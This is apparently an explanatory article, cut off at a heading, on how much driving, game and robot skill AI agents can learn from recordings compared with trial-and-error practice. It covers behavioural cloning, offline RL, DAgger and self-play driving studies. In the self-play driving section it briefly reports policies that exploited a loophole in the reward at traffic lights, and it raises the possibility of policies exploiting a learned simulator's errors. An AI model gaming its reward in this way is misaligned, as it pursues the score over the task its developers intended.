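# How much practical skill AI agents can learn from passive prediction alone

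## What passive prediction and agentic skill mean

Developers can train an AI system to act in two broad ways. They can train it to predict recordings of what people or other machines did, or they can let it try actions and learn from what happens. Recordings are cheap and plentiful, and nothing breaks while a model trains on them. Trying actions takes time and money, and with a car or a robot it can do damage. Developers therefore have reason to ask how much skill an agent can learn from prediction alone. The question also matters to safety researchers, some of whom hope for systems that predict the world and pursue no goals in it. What such a system could do if someone put it to work depends on how much practical skill it gains by learning to predict.

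Riding a bicycle illustrates the difference. If a system had every cycling video on the internet but no bicycle, it could see posture, pedalling and many falls, but steering would be harder to learn. A rider who wants to turn right at speed first has to steer briefly left, and a rider who starts to tip has to steer along a curve to bring the wheels back underneath. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) give both facts as reasons why a bicycle robot is harder to control than a legged one. They trained such a robot by trial and error in a physics simulation, then transferred what it had learned to the real machine, which jumped onto tables 75 centimetres and one metre high with a success rate of 94%. They could hardly have started from video, since no large collection of it exists for a machine of that shape.

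People tend to overestimate how much they learn from watching. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed volunteers a three-second video of a dart hitting the bull's-eye, either once or twenty times. Volunteers who watched it twenty times expected higher scores, but those who threw a dart did no better than those who had watched once. Kardas and O'Brien attribute this to viewers learning which steps to take but not how the steps feel. Watching can teach more in other skills. *Looking to Learn*, a study of the golf swing, cites earlier work on movement sequences in which watching taught about as much as physical practice. This difference is roughly what one would expect if viewers can see the order of the steps but mostly can't see the force and timing. Human viewers also have years of practice at moving their own bodies, so even they never learn from watching alone.

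For machines, the question is how much agentic skill passive prediction can produce and what practice adds. *Passive prediction* means training a model to predict recorded data (text, video, actions) that its own behaviour did not influence. *Agentic skill* is the ability to reach a goal through a sequence of actions, each chosen based on the results of earlier ones. The last part of that definition matters most. A system that can recite correct instructions for cycling knows something about cycling, but to have the skill it must also respond to each wobble with the correction that particular wobble requires.

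### Policies, rewards and what a model can predict

An agent receives observations and takes actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. A *trajectory* is a record of one attempt at a task, containing the observations, the actions and, if they were recorded, the rewards. A *reward* is a numerical score for what just happened, such as a small bonus for every metre the bicycle moves closer to its destination.

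Several kinds of model that sound quite different turn out to be predictions of different parts of a trajectory, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out. With p(A | B) for the probability of A given B, they are:

- a policy: p(action | history, goal)
- a passive world model: p(next observation | past observations)
- an action-conditioned world model: p(next observation | history, action)
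- an inverse dynamics model: p(action | what came before it, what came after it)

A *world model* predicts what an agent will observe next, usually given an action. An *inverse dynamics model* infers which action someone took between two recorded moments. This is useful because most video has no record of actions. A Minecraft video on the web shows the screen but not the keys and mouse movements behind it. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play while software logged their key presses, trained an inverse dynamics model on those sessions, and used it to label web video with actions. Because the model could use later frames as well as earlier ones, it only had to infer which key explained a visible result, whereas a policy has to predict what the player will do next. The model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same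 sessions.

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy from recordings: train the model to predict the demonstrator's next action. Write hₜ for the history up to moment t, aₜ for the action, g for the goal and π for the policy. Cloning maximises

Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g), summed over the recorded steps.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy to increase reward through trial and error. With sₜ for the state of the environment and r for the reward, it maximises

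E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)], averaged over the trajectories that π itself produces.

The two formulas differ in what they add up and where the data come from. Cloning uses a fixed set of the demonstrator's histories, while in RL the policy generates the histories, so the situations it learns from change as it changes. Zhu notes that a cloned policy trains on the demonstrator's histories but then acts on its own, where small errors can lead it into situations the recordings hardly cover. Cloning also has no explicit mechanism for getting better than the demonstrator.

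*Offline RL* sits between the two. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as RL from a dataset that another policy collected once and that stays fixed throughout training. The aim is still to maximise reward, so the learner may do things that the policy that collected the data seldom did. The learner relies on that policy's trial and error and tries nothing itself until training is over.

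### Five grades of training data

These methods need different data, and the data fall into five grades, each closer to practice than the one before.

| Grade | What the learner gets | For a bicycle | Interaction | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recordings without actions | Observations only | Videos of cyclists | No | No |
| 2. Recordings with actions | Observations and the demonstrator's actions | Videos plus measured steering and leaning | No | No |
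| 3. Logs with rewards | Observations, actions and scores | The same, plus distance gained and falls | No | Only the logged agent's |
| 4. Practice inside a simulator learned from recordings | Experience that a world model generates | Riding inside a video model of cycling | No | Yes |
| 5. Practice in the real environment | Whatever its own actions bring about | Riding and falling off | Yes | Usually |

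*Learning Predictive Models From Observation and Interaction* (Schmeckpeper, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes two problems for robots that learn from video of people. The video has no record of the actions as commands, and a human wrist and a robot gripper do not take the same commands. A model trained only on such video may predict the next frame very well and still have no way to move anything. Recording the actions solves the first problem, but it solves the second only if the demonstrator used the same controls as the robot.

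*Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) shows what rewards add, using a simulated bicycle that learned to ride to a target a kilometre away. The training log came from a policy that pushed the handlebars and shifted the rider's weight at random, in episodes of at most a fifth of a second of simulated time. From 5,000 such episodes, under seventeen minutes in all, the algorithm produced policies that reached the target about 95% of the time. Behavioural cloning on the same log would have produced a rider that steers at random, because it copies the logged actions. The rewards allowed the algorithm to work out which random actions had helped.

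In the fourth grade, *imagination training*, the learner practises, but only against a world model trained on recordings. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and uses "rollout" for a sequence the model generates. The distinction matters because a rollout can be wrong. If the recordings don't show what follows an action, the world model's prediction is a guess, and the learner practises against it.

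A simulator that engineers write from known physics, like the one Fahmi and colleagues used, falls between the real environment and a learned simulator. It isn't limited by recordings, as a learned simulator is, but it can still be wrong about the real machine. This problem doesn't arise for a video game, because the game program is the real environment.

### Interaction, trial and error, and deployment

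People call a system "passive" in three different senses, and it can be passive in one sense but active in another.

*Interaction* is training in which the learner's own actions change the observations of the real environment that it then learns from. The output of a world model does not count as such an observation. *Trial and error* means improving by trying actions and keeping those that score well, whether in the real environment or in a learned simulation of it. Imagination training is therefore trial and error without interaction. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes the reverse, interaction without trial and error. A video model generates pictures of a task going well, and the agent explores under that guidance and learns from its own play which actions lead to which pictures. The training uses no reward, so the agent never keeps an action because it scored well.

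A model trained only on passive prediction can act once someone connects its outputs to a steering wheel or a keyboard. A language model is connected through a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. Those results become part of the history the model predicts from, so it can respond to what it has caused even though its training is finished. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using a small artificial world of linked variables. They trained a network to imitate an expert program that first experimented on the variables and then used what it had found. At test time the network ran its own experiments and used causal links that were absent from all its training data.

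### Where recorded data comes from

Most recordings of competent behaviour show people who have already practised. The cyclists in the videos fell off when they were learning, and the paid players whose Minecraft sessions Baker and colleagues logged already knew the game. A model that learns to predict these people gets the results of their trial and error without repeating it, so if it then performs well, that is partly because they practised. Their skill also leaves gaps in the recordings. Good riders rarely come close to falling, so videos of them rarely show how to recover.

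Logs from machines vary more. *Learning from the Test* (2026), a paper on testing RL agents, lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents among the usual ways of collecting them. When the logs come from previously trained agents, the "passive" learner learns from the results of someone else's RL run. The random cyclist's log contains about as little skill as a log can, but even there something had to push the handlebars to produce the consequences it records.

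Even when a learner works from a fixed log, its developers can also draw on practice by watching how its policies perform and adjusting the setup. Lagoudakis and Parr noticed that most of a full random episode took place after the bicycle had entered what they call a "death spiral", so they cut the episodes short. The short episodes no longer contained a clear signal of failure, so they added a reward term for the bicycle's lean. They also watched how the learned policies rode, and set the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, to a value that seemed to make the results more robust.

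Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, distinguish strict offline RL, in which developers train one policy and deploy it as it is, from a version that many papers follow without saying so, in which developers train many policies, run them in the live environment and report the best. They also note that earlier methods with learned simulators copied the rule for when an episode ends straight from the target environment. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already objected that choosing settings by testing policies in the live environment breaks the offline assumption. They found that developers can avoid this, at least sometimes, because policies can be ranked reliably from the log alone with some care over the algorithm and the method for estimating the value of actions.

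Prediction error on recordings is often no substitute for a live test. Baker and colleagues trained a model on web data and measured its error on paid players' sessions that it had not trained on. That error began to rise after seven passes through the web data, but the model's play in the game showed no matching decline. Using the error to decide when to stop training would have meant stopping too early.

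Testing eight policies in the environment and keeping the best one passes at most three bits of information to the final policy. That is far too little to contain the skill of riding a bicycle, so the skill must have come from the log. But three bits can be enough to separate a policy that rides from one that crashes, and Jackson and colleagues warn that tuning can change results dramatically. Researchers also make such choices for months during a project. It seems fair to count a policy selected this way as passively trained, but not as proof that the skill can be learned without trying anything in the environment.

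### What would count as evidence

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two learners on the same task, with comparable data, where only one interacts with the environment. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this with Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two networks of the same design on identical batches of experience in the same order. One network played the game and generated the experience for both, while the other played only when the researchers measured its score. They call this setup "tandem" learning. The passive network generally failed to learn well from the same data that was enough for the active one.

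That result concerns logs with rewards, because both networks learned by estimating how much reward each action would bring. Behavioural cloning does not estimate rewards, so the result may not apply to it.

Passive learning can also fail because of the algorithm. Lagoudakis and Parr gave their log of random cycling to Q-learning, an older RL method, as well as to their own method. Q-learning never reached the target, even with a hundred passes through the data. A researcher who had tried only Q-learning would have wrongly concluded that one cannot learn to ride from such a log. One well-documented passive success is therefore stronger evidence than one failure. Failures start to count as evidence against passive learning when several good methods fail on the same data and practice succeeds.

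Comparable data is the hardest condition to meet. A system that practises usually ends up with more data than the passive system, as well as rewards the passive system never had. Often it also starts from the passive system's weights, so its lead shows how much practice adds to observation but not what practice could have done alone. Measuring that requires a third system that practises from scratch, which Baker and colleagues included in their Minecraft experiments.

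## Driving by imitation

Driving was one of the first practical skills researchers taught a neural network by imitation. They soon found that recordings of good drivers rarely show how to recover from mistakes.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than from a person's driving. Each scene was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road. After this training, the network steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a human driver, and warned that it would then also need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

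The next version did learn from a person, as Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and learned to output the direction in which the driver was steering. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the images included no examples of recovering from a drift. Pomerleau therefore used software to make 14 altered copies of each image, which looked as if the van were up to 1.75 metres further left or right, and to correct the steering direction for each. After about five minutes of human driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

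The driver supplied the ordinary steering, and the recoveries came from a geometrical formula that aimed the van at the point ahead that the driver had been steering towards. This works for lane keeping because only the van's own position changes. Nobody has a similar formula for what to do after cutting in front of a lorry, where the right action depends on how the lorry driver reacts.

### How small errors add up

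Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned Pomerleau's worry into a mathematical bound. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). On the expert's own recordings, a cloned policy picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the steps. In the worst case, one wrong action takes the car somewhere that the recordings never show, and the policy never finds its way back. Then:

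- the chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive is at most e × T
- a mistake costs at most T, since the drive has only T steps
- the expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T = eT²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, the total for a drive that goes wrong at every step. A policy can reach this bound if it always gets the first step wrong and would copy the expert perfectly afterwards. Its average error is 1%, but it can get all 100 steps wrong. If it instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, and the first mistake still ruins the rest of the drive, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average.

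Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

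The bound is then on the order of u × e × T, where u is the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover with only one lost step, u is 1 and the example comes to 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1 lost step. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. Also, e now measures errors in the situations the learner gets into rather than the expert's, and these may be harder to learn. Both formulas are worst-case bounds, so a real policy may do far better than either suggests.

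Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner had to copy it from the screen image. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 images each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

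In DAgger, the learner interacts with its environment but doesn't learn by trial and error, because the expert still supplies every correct action. The interaction serves only to find the situations where the learner needs those actions. Finding them on a public road would require letting a half-trained policy drive.

### When the penalty disappears and when it gets worse

Later theory showed that cloning can avoid the T² without any interaction. The older argument multiplies the error per step by T to get the chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead bounded that chance directly from whole trajectories, and found that it need not grow with their length. With n recorded trajectories, a set Π of candidate policies and a maximum total reward R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

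8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If the whole drive earns at most one point, say for arriving, its length drops out entirely. The result has four main conditions:

- The learner maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, as in the cloning formula given earlier.
- The expert's policy is one of the candidates in Π.
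- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do.
- The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation.

Under these conditions, and without further assumptions, no method that questions the expert during training can do better in general. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, where the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. The shortfall did grow in a bracket-closing task, where longer strings required a more complex expert.

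Human drivers fit at least two of the conditions poorly. They don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and they may react to something the cameras missed. In the second case, no candidate policy can match them, and the length of the drive can again multiply the remaining error. When the expert's behavior varies and every step carries a reward, the T² factor can return too, and in the worst case questioning the expert doesn't remove it.

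Steering is also hard to imitate because the angle of a wheel is continuous, so a learned angle is nearly always slightly off. A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the expert exactly most of the time. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small deviations can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof assumes that the learner has only recordings of the expert and no information about how the system responds to its controls. It also assumes that the expert and the learned policy are both smooth and deterministic, except that the learned policy may add random noise whose distribution is the same in every situation.

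The proof uses two systems whose recordings are too similar to tell apart. A correction that steadies one destabilises the other, so a learner that can't identify its system will sometimes make things worse. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any policy they had trained.

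The result also covers offline RL, so recorded rewards don't solve the problem, but more complex policies may. One option is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Another is a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. If they don't, and the system may be unstable, no algorithm can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

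A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), describes a simple way to get the spread, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the expert has to correct the results. The recordings then contain enough recoveries that nobody needs to ask the expert about the learner's mistakes. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, this method supplies the missing examples while the learner remains passive. Recordings of ordinary driving lack recoveries because of how they are made, so in principle recoveries can be recorded too, although on a road that means knocking a real driver off course.

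### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A policy can also predict the driver's actions well from something that did not cause them. Pomerleau reports an early example in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. His network, ALVINN, learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

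de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, named the problem and illustrated it with a brake light. Suppose a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if it brakes, so it may not stop for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian and drives better.

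Testing on further recordings does not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment using scenes from the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network saw the car's recent path and the other did not. The network with the path predicted held-out actions better but drove worse. It covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the other network, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the network with the path also needed more human interventions. A network can learn to rely on past movement because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago.

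*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, describes low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. Low error may not even be necessary, since Baker and colleagues' Minecraft policy kept playing well while its error on held-out sessions rose.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that requires interaction. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then either run it with different subsets to see which earns the most reward, or ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. More informative recordings can partly replace this interaction. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during a demonstration to guide the network's attention to the relevant parts of the image, which made it more robust to misleading cues.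 This helps only when the driver looked at the real cause.

### Imitation and practice in the same scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared imitation and practice at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. They cut recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss in them. The recordings contained the cars' movements but not the driving commands, so the researchers inferred the commands with an inverse dynamics model.

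They then trained four kinds of policy. The first used behavioural cloning. The second used closed-loop imitation, in which the policy drives in a simulator and learns to produce trajectories like the human ones. The third used RL alone, with a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge, and the fourth combined cloning with RL. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data collided or left the road.

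| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver (all scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning plus RL | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

Imitation handled ordinary traffic well, and closed-loop imitation had the fewest failures across all scenes. In the hardest 1%, however, cloning plus reinforcement learning (RL) had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55% fewer than cloning alone. In a sample of failures that Lu and colleagues examined, closed-loop imitation clipped objects in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for cloning plus RL. A path that brushes a parked car looks almost the same as one that just misses it. Lu and colleagues suggest that an imitator is insensitive to small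 collisions because nothing in its training penalises them.

Cloning also needed a lot of data to learn what to avoid. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes, the failure rate in such scenes rose to 7.66% for cloning but only to 3.61% for the combined policy.

Some of the safety gain may come from caution, since the combined policy covered less distance. In a separate test, a small reward for progress got the car further without making it much less safe. The simulator may also have made the combined policy look worse than it was. Other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, and in 15 of the policy's 40 sampled failures, one of them hit the policy's car after it had left the recorded path.

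A policy trained by RL alone, without imitating human drivers, did about as well as closed-loop imitation in the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, though, it failed more than twice as often, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. With this simple reward and this amount of practice, the policy needed human recordings to learn ordinary driving.

### Drivers that never saw a person drive

More practice changed that result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving with no human data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The policy beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks, including in recorded scenes with human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. A system can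 therefore learn to drive well in simulation without observing human drivers.

The policy still received the positions of cars and lanes directly, so it did not have to learn to detect them. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that training used only synthetic maps and vehicles that all handled alike. The incident rate was also measured in simulation, so it is not an estimate of safety on real roads.

Self-play also has trouble teaching customs that the reward leaves out. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people, and it uses a model of human driving to keep them closer to that behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Apple's approach for the streets of Tartu, in Estonia. The policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through test intersections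 without collisions. But they ignored stop signs and exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights. They also relied too much on other cars to cooperate, as copies of the same policy do in self-play but other drivers may not.

More practice does not necessarily fix this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) followed self-play policies through 100 billion steps and found that scale alone did not prepare them for traffic that behaved differently. Apple's team had varied the reward weights during training, which produced both cautious and aggressive drivers in the same simulation. The benchmark's designers credit this variety with making the policy more general. Recordings of people already contain the customs and much of the variety, so an imitator can learn them without anyone writing them into a reward.

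*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares a planning network trained on human trajectories with the same network trained through self-play. For self-play, the researchers first used RL to train a teacher policy that received the positions of cars and lanes. They then used DAgger to train a second policy, which received only rendered images, to imitate the teacher. Finally, they adapted the second policy's vision to real camera images. They tested two versions of the network in a photorealistic simulator, where a higher driving score is better.

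| Planner and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler planner, human trajectories | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Simpler planner, self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| Stronger planner, human trajectories | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Stronger planner, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Practice helped most in the medium scenes. In the extreme scenes, the human-trained planners did better, by a wide margin for the stronger planner. At Waymo, practice had helped most in the hardest scenes, possibly because Waymo's policies practised in difficult scenes from real traffic, while self-play prepares a policy only for situations that its own copies create. The stronger planner's average gain is also small, and a modified version that still learned from human trajectories scored 38.1.

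*DriveZero* (2026) also separates practice from vision. A policy learns by driving in simulation, and a camera-based network then imitates its trajectories without practising in rendered scenes. The network learns passively, but it imitates a machine that learned by trial and error.

### Practice in learned simulators

Apple's simulator and the one used by Rowe and colleagues follow rules that engineers wrote. Several groups now build simulators from recordings instead, so that a driving policy can practise in scenes that look like real streets. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy receives images from several cameras and chooses a path, the simulator moves the car along it, and a world model generates what the cameras would see next. In a published method the paper cites, the world model stays fixed while the policy learns from rewards for safety, progress, comfort and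 keeping to the centre of the lane.

This is imagination training, and it could give a driver the benefits of trial and error without putting anyone at risk. But if the recordings contain few near-collisions, the world model is least reliable in those situations, where imitation is also weakest. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that learning in a world model needs much less real interaction but is sensitive to the model's errors and biases.

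The first results are favourable but hard to assess. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a policy that practised in a learned simulator had substantially fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than leading systems that had not. The tests also took place in simulation, so they can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. For *X-World 1.6*, the company's own road testers noticed that the car drove better, but the developers published no figures from the road.

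*AXE* (2026), a technical report on a simulated driving challenge, describes a policy that first imitates real driving logs and then practises by RL, an increasingly common order. The practice takes place in a simulator that reconstructs scenes in 3D, where any collision or departure from the road ends the attempt. Imitation is still the dominant way to train systems that drive directly from sensor data, according to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026). RL that starts from raw camera data is still unstable and needs a lot of experience, so developers have a practical reason to begin with recordings even when they plan to add practice later.

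## Learning games from records of play

Games make it easier to compare learning from recordings with learning from practice, because websites have saved millions of matches between people, and a program can play against itself millions of times without damaging anything. Most records also show who won, so a learner can use offline RL as well as behavioural cloning, and in principle do better than the people in the records. But offline RL can do worse than behavioural cloning, and sometimes it fails completely.

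### A player and a passenger

In the tandem experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues, a passive network did far worse than the active one whose data it shared. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein found something similar in kittens in 1963. They linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a small gondola that followed the same path. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. The comparison is loose, because the riding kitten never found out which of its own movements led to which view, while the passive network receives every action together with its result and only lacks control over which actions the active network tries.

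Both networks used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the *value* of each action (the total future reward it is likely to bring) and picks the action with the highest estimate. The active network usually picked that action but occasionally acted at random to explore. It played each of 57 Atari games for 200 million steps, and the passive network usually performed far worse by the end. Halfway through training, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and this worsened over time.

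In a second version, Ostrovski's team trained one network normally, stopped, and copied it. The original kept playing without learning, while the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy started out as skilled as the original, yet its scores collapsed in all but the easiest games. Passive training of this kind can therefore destroy a skill the network already has.

The researchers tested three possible causes:

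- Q-learning computes its training targets partly from its own estimates, so an early error can grow. When the passive network used targets from the active network instead, it stopped overestimating, but most of the gap in scores remained.
- The data may contain too few examples of actions that the active network rates as poor. When the active network acted at random more often, the gap narrowed. A larger store of past experience also helped, but it mostly delayed the decline.
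- The network has to guess the values of rare actions from those of common ones, and it may guess badly. In one test, the passive network took all but its last layer from the active network and trained only that layer. It then did about as well as the active network.

Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that poor data and bad guesses together cause the failure, and that the recycled estimates worsen it but do not cause it. Extra training on the same data lowered the passive network's scores further, so too little training was not the problem.

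Two changes closed much of the gap between the passive and active networks. The first was to let the passive network practice. It did much better when 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, and the gap disappeared at 50%. The second change, which required no practice, was to train the passive network to reproduce the active network's value estimates for every available action, including those the active network had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap, and closed it in some games, because the estimates gave the passive network the information it had lacked about actions missing from the log.

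The result also depends on how much data the learner has. In these experiments, the networks usually trained on only the latest million steps of play. An earlier Atari study got strong results from offline RL using all 200 million steps of a training run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset explains the difference.

### Why untried actions look too good

The failure starts with the rule that Q-learning uses to update its estimates. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in situation s. After the learner sees a reward r and a next situation s′, it moves its estimate towards

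r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. The maximum includes actions that nobody in the log ever took.

Suppose a character in a game can go left, go right or jump, and the true values of these actions are 5, 4 and 1. The log contains many examples of going left and right but none of jumping, so the network learns the first two values correctly but has no data for the third. An estimate of −2 for jumping would do no harm, but an estimate of 9 would make the character jump every time. The update rule would also use the 9 to calculate the value of the previous situation, making that value too high, and the error would spread to earlier situations. When there are many untried actions, at least one estimate is likely to be too high, and taking the maximum selects that one.

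An active learner with the same wrong guess would jump, receive a reward of 1, and lower its estimate. It can correct overestimates by acting on them and underestimates by exploring, but a learner with a fixed log can do neither. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate values.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, in which the learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties for actions it has less data on. With a penalty of 6, the imagined 9 for jumping becomes 3, so the character goes left. A related remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that the players in the log could plausibly have taken. With either remedy, if jumping really is worth 9 but nobody in the log tried it, the learner will never find out.

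### The combination lock

A log may also contain nothing useful about good play at all. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much data a learner needs if the policy that collects it has to be fixed in advance, without any knowledge of the environment. Let A be the number of actions, S the number of states the environment can be in, and H the number of steps in an episode. To come within ε of the best possible total reward, the learner can need on the order of

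A^min(S−1, H) / ε² episodes.

This holds even for the best logging policy and the best learning algorithm. If a learner can choose its actions based on earlier results, the number of episodes it needs is only polynomial in these quantities, and so grows far more slowly as the task gets longer.

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. In a lock with 4 buttons and 10 steps, one button at each step moves the lock forward, and the other three jam it until the next attempt. The only reward comes after the tenth correct press. The lock has 11 states (ten positions and the jammed state), so the exponent is min(10, 10) = 10.

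If the presses are random, the chance of opening the lock in one attempt is 1 in 4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the log will need about a million attempts to contain one success. An adaptive learner can see whether the lock has moved forward. It tries the buttons for the first step until one works, then repeats that press and starts on the second step. It needs at most 4 attempts per step, or 40 in total. The ε² in the formula is there because rewards vary by chance, so the learner has to observe them many times to estimate their average.

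Xiao and colleagues show that someone who does not know the combination does best by pressing all buttons equally often, since favouring one button makes locks that rely on the others harder to open. Starting attempts partway through the combination would help. If an experimenter could set the lock to any position and try any button there, a modest number of trials would be enough, even if all of them were planned in advance. The million attempts are needed because unguided play rarely reaches the late positions. Random riding was enough for Lagoudakis and Parr's simulated bicycle, probably because a fraction of a second of it already produces many of the wobbles that a rider has to correct.

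The bound does not apply to records of experts, because experts act with knowledge of the environment. One recording of someone who knows the combination contains all ten presses. The expert, or whoever taught the expert, has already made the forty attempts or the million. More generally, records of good play cover the situations that good play leads to, and a learner needs little else to match the expert.

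Improving on the expert is harder. Suppose a player always takes a prize of 9 lying next to the lock, while the lock contains a prize of 10. Records of this player show nearly perfect play but contain no information about the combination. Xiao and colleagues proved that the exponential bound still applies when the logging policy is already good, so halving its remaining shortfall can take just as many episodes.

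They also examined the standard tests of offline RL and found that the promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this unrealistic and warn that it favours methods, such as pessimism, that exploit such data. The assumption that such data exists is more realistic for popular games, which millions of people have played well and in many different ways, but it fails for a task that nobody has yet learned to do.

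### Go and chess

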